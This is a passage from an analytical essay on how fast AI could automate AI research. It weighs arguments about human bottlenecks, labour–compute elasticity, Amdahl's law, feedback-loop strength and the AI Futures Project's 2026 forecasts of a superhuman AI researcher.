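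Newman's follow-up quotes a good argument from Lifland against a long gap. Short coding tasks are easy to train on because a computer can check them. Coding projects that take a person months are much harder to train on, because the intermediate steps have no clear test and the goal is often vague. An AI that could do all such projects would already have learned to work without clear feedback, and other research skills might then follow quickly. This argument is strongest for planning and persistence, and weaker for setting research direction, where even the final outcome may be hard to judge.

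Newman also named evidence that would help settle the dispute. His objections would be weaker if AI gave at least modest help with more and more research tasks. The forecast would look too optimistic if AI sped up only a fixed set of tasks, or if people had to supervise as much as before. Anthropic's 2026 inventory supports the forecast on the spread of AI help, since Claude shared or led more than 90% of the measured work by August. The evidence on supervision is mixed, because Claude led far more of the work than in February but none of it was fully autonomous.

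The AI Futures Project moved partway towards Newman's view for a time. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had. A significant reason was that the forecasters now expected less speedup from AI before it could do all the coding.

### The slow corporations

Suppose AI does reach the point where it can replace every researcher. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 post, tries to estimate the resulting speedup by asking how much an AI company would lose if its staff were slower, fewer and less skilled. It compares three imaginary companies:

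| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Today's median at leading AI companies | Today's mix, after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

All three get the same total computing, 10 million chip-years. SlowCorp has so many chips because it must use that computing in a week. AutomatedCorp's 50 years stand for one calendar year in which AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people.

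The author guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. AutomatedCorp improves on NormalCorp by at least as much as NormalCorp improves on SlowCorp, so it should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. The author's best guess is about 20 times. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain the difference.

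There is a possible explanation in how well labour can replace chips. Suppose that labour and chips start out equally important, and treat the speed, number and skill of researchers as a single quantity. The standard economic formula then gives these results for 50 times less and 50 times more labour, with the same chips:

| Elasticity between labour and chips | 50× less labour | 50× more labour |
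|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50× slower | No speedup |
| 0.5 | 26× slower | 2× faster |
| 1 | 7× slower | 7× faster |
| 2.58 | 2.7× slower | 19× faster |

The loss and the gain are equal only when the elasticity is 1. If it is 0.5, SlowCorp could be 26 times slower while AutomatedCorp is no more than twice as fast, so inferring the gain from the loss would overstate it. At 2.58, the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, the same inference understates the gain.

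The post illustrates this objection with a wheat field, where losing most of the water ruins the harvest but extra water hardly helps. It replies that AI research has already coped with huge changes in its mix of inputs. AI research now uses over ten million times as much computing as in 2012, yet researchers have not become the only input that matters. The post also imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. They could use the same argument to doubt that staff as fast as humans would help them, but we know that such staff would. We should expect to gain from faster staff too, unless humans happen to be at the point where extra labour stops being useful.

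A commenter objected to counting total computing, arguing that the number of experiments near the size of the largest models may matter instead. That number has grown much less, because the largest models have grown too. Researchers probably couldn't have invented reasoning models by experimenting on systems as small as GPT-2. If so, the history since 2012 doesn't show that labour can make up for scarce experiments.

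The author suggested that an automated company could build smaller models so that it could run many experiments close to full size. This might mean using about 1,000 times less training compute, a loss equivalent to a bit over four years of algorithmic progress. At a speedup of 20, the company would make up four years in about ten weeks. This answer is reasonable if the small models are large enough to show the abilities the company wants to improve, but whether they are is disputed.

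The comparison has smaller problems too. A week is an awkward length of time for people to do research, which makes SlowCorp look worse. Adding staff also brings diminishing returns. The author allows for this by changing the headcount only fivefold on one side and fiftyfold on the other.

AutomatedCorp has no human staff, so the argument assumes there is no human limit rather than testing for one. It still helps show how small the human-only share has to become. If chips alone would limit research to 20 times its old speed, and nothing else can happen during the human part, human work that takes 5% of the original time would lower the limit to 10. Human work that takes 1% would lower it only to about 17. Removing the last fraction of a percent of human work therefore matters very little for a speedup of 20, though it matters a great deal for one of 2,000.

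### Compounding gains with people still in charge

Some forecasts of fast progress don't require AI to set research directions. Anthropic accepts that choosing problems may be the work that matters most, but argues that AI rarely advances through sudden insight. Ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Between them, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is work Claude does well. People can then spend most of their time setting directions, and each can steer far more research. Anthropic therefore expects compounding acceleration even if Claude never develops good research taste.

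The first part of this argument is convincing. If setting direction originally took 5% of researchers' time, researchers who did nothing else could direct up to 20 times as much research. But that gain comes only once. For the gains to keep compounding, each hour of direction has to cover more and more research.

This could happen without any improvement in AI's taste. A researcher who used to choose every experiment might instead set a goal for a week of experiments, and later for a month. The trial by Chen and colleagues, in which agents did equally well with and without human ideas, suggests that people can delegate this much when the goal and the score are fixed. It is unknown how much they can delegate when success is harder to measure.

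If most progress is incremental and AI finds the small improvements faster, but new designs still arrive every few years, the small improvements will run out sooner after each new design. In the model-training contest that Cunningham and Shetty studied, one human invention saved as much time as many of the AI contributions combined.

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, which it considers unlikely, progress stalls because good judgement does not come from more computing and data, or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, people keep setting directions and judging results while AI does most of the rest. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks the evidence favours this future, though it already has far more new ideas, tools and simulations than it can pursue.

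Those numbers mean that each person does 100 to 1,000 times as much. By Amdahl's formula, that requires a human-only share of between 1% and 0.1% of the work. Anthropic's "single-digit fraction" for direction-setting would allow at most a 100-fold increase, before counting any time for judging results. A 1,000-fold increase is possible if the human-only share keeps shrinking, or if extra AI work can make up for scarce human judgement.

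In the third future, AI systems build their own successors, people mostly work on oversight and verification, and the supply of computing determines the pace. But the human work would also limit the pace if AI development had to wait for it. Suppose training a new model takes 90 days and people take another 30 to decide whether it is safe to use. If AI cut the training to 7 days, each generation would take 37 days instead of 120, so development would be about three times as fast even though training was about 13 times as fast. People might sensibly choose to keep the 30-day review despite the delay.

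### Lambert: better engineering, scarcer ideas

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) agrees that AI will take over much of the work but doubts that this will lead to general superintelligence. He predicts that models will be superhuman at the engineering of large chip clusters within a few years, that experiments will become much easier to run, and that good ideas will become more valuable compared with good execution. Lambert suspects that researchers at the leading companies expect AI to surpass them because they see how quickly it is improving at engineering.

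Lambert's reasoning depends on which parts of AI development have clear measures of success. A computer can measure how many words a chip processes per second or what an answer costs, so agents can improve these numbers by trial and error. But such gains have a physical limit: if a company's chips do 40% of the calculations they are capable of, perfect engineering can make them at most 2.5 times as productive. Lambert expects companies to make the easy efficiency gains within a few years, and to make further large gains by designing chips and models together.

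In Lambert's account, humans still have to find the ideas that would make models different in kind. This boundary is less firm than it sounds, because Lambert also finds it reasonable to expect AI to automate pretraining research within two or three years, at least the choice of architecture and data for the current class of models. Those choices already involve a good deal of direction-setting. Someone who expects faster progress could reply that nobody knows in advance which change to an architecture will produce a new kind of model.

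TasteVal can't show whether models or experts will have the next important idea, because neither group's solutions had a major component that was new.

### Naam: the loop is too weak even without people

The writer Ramez Naam expects slower progress for reasons other than human bottlenecks. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he asks whether fully autonomous AI research would accelerate without limit. He concludes that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His reasons include sharply diminishing returns and the growing resources companies need to keep up the current pace.

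Such a loop sustains itself only if each improvement leads to another at least as large. If Naam is right, each improvement in the present loop leads to another only 10 to 20% as large. An initial improvement of 1 then leads to a further 0.1 to 0.2, then to a still smaller one, for a total of between 1.11 and 1.25. AI would make AI research somewhat more productive, but progress would still depend on people, money and chips from outside the loop.

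Other estimates are higher. The figures that Cunningham and his co-authors use for Anthropic imply a return of a bit more than half, and Tadepalli's central estimates are above the threshold. The disagreement is mostly about how fast research gets harder and how much improvements in AI raise research output, both of which are poorly measured. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so.

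Naam wrote in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. In November, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. This is evidence of acceleration, but it doesn't refute Naam, because a weak feedback loop combined with more chips and staff could also produce a doubling.

In a second post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam doubts that running large numbers of agents in parallel will make AI dramatically more capable. If he is right, AutomatedCorp's advantage in numbers over NormalCorp matters less than it seems.

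### One bottleneck after another

*On the Brutality of Amdahl's Law*, a LessWrong post from November 2026, describes a middle scenario in which AI removes one bottleneck after another but overall growth remains steady and exponential. Whether that happens depends on how large the successive bottlenecks are.

If a project has ten stages of ten days each and AI makes one more stage instant every year, the project gets 11% faster in the first year, when it drops from 100 days to 90. In the ninth year its speed doubles, because it drops from 20 days to 10. Removing equal bottlenecks at a steady rate therefore makes the growth rate rise each year. For the growth rate to stay constant, AI has to remove the same proportion of the remaining time each year. If it removes a fifth, the project speeds up by 25% a year.

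Steady growth is plausible if the remaining stages get harder to automate. AI itself may also improve no faster than before, because ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli estimates that research has to grow about 2.4-fold a year to keep AI progress steady. If removing bottlenecks sped up research by that much each year, with staff and chips fixed, AI would only keep improving at its present pace.

Epoch AI reaches a similar possibility using a different approach. Its model limits how many researchers, human or AI, can usefully work in parallel, and lets better technology raise that limit. If the limit rises at least as fast as research inputs, it doesn't affect whether an explosion occurs. If it rises more slowly than the inputs but faster than the technology, an explosion still occurs, but later. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the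 growth rate without making it keep rising.

The best reply to the view that research will always hit another bottleneck is that the human bottlenecks could run out. Once AI takes over the last task that people do, only other things can limit progress, such as chips, training time or the difficulty of the problems. These limits might still keep progress only exponential.

### The 2026 forecasts

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began to forecast the automation of coding from measured speedups. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an automated coder as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project had previously relied on time horizons, but it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

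The forecasters prefer to take the speedup that AI gives engineers, subtract 1, and estimate how long the result takes to double. If engineers work 3 times as fast with AI, the result is 2. After one doubling it is 4, which means engineers work 5 times as fast. They extend this trend until the speedup reaches the level they expect from an automated coder.

This method assumes that the human-only share of coding keeps shrinking. If that share stayed fixed, the speedup would level off near its ceiling and the excess would stop doubling.

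Three months later, the group shortened its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic with METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of it. They concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development substantially. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028.

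A speedup of 1.7 is weak evidence about the last human tasks, because Amdahl's formula allows it even if 59% of the original work never gets faster. The estimate is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times. To get from a speedup of about 1.7 to a superhuman AI researcher within about a year, the forecasters have to assume that AI will soon learn the remaining research skills, including setting direction and judging results.

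Their current definition of the milestone makes this assumption somewhat easier to accept. Lifland and colleagues describe it as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. An AI workforce could pass that test with worse research taste than the best people if its speed and numbers made up for the difference. The company might then still benefit from keeping some people to choose research directions. So the forecast could come true in 2027 with human judgement still valuable, although research would no longer have to wait for it.
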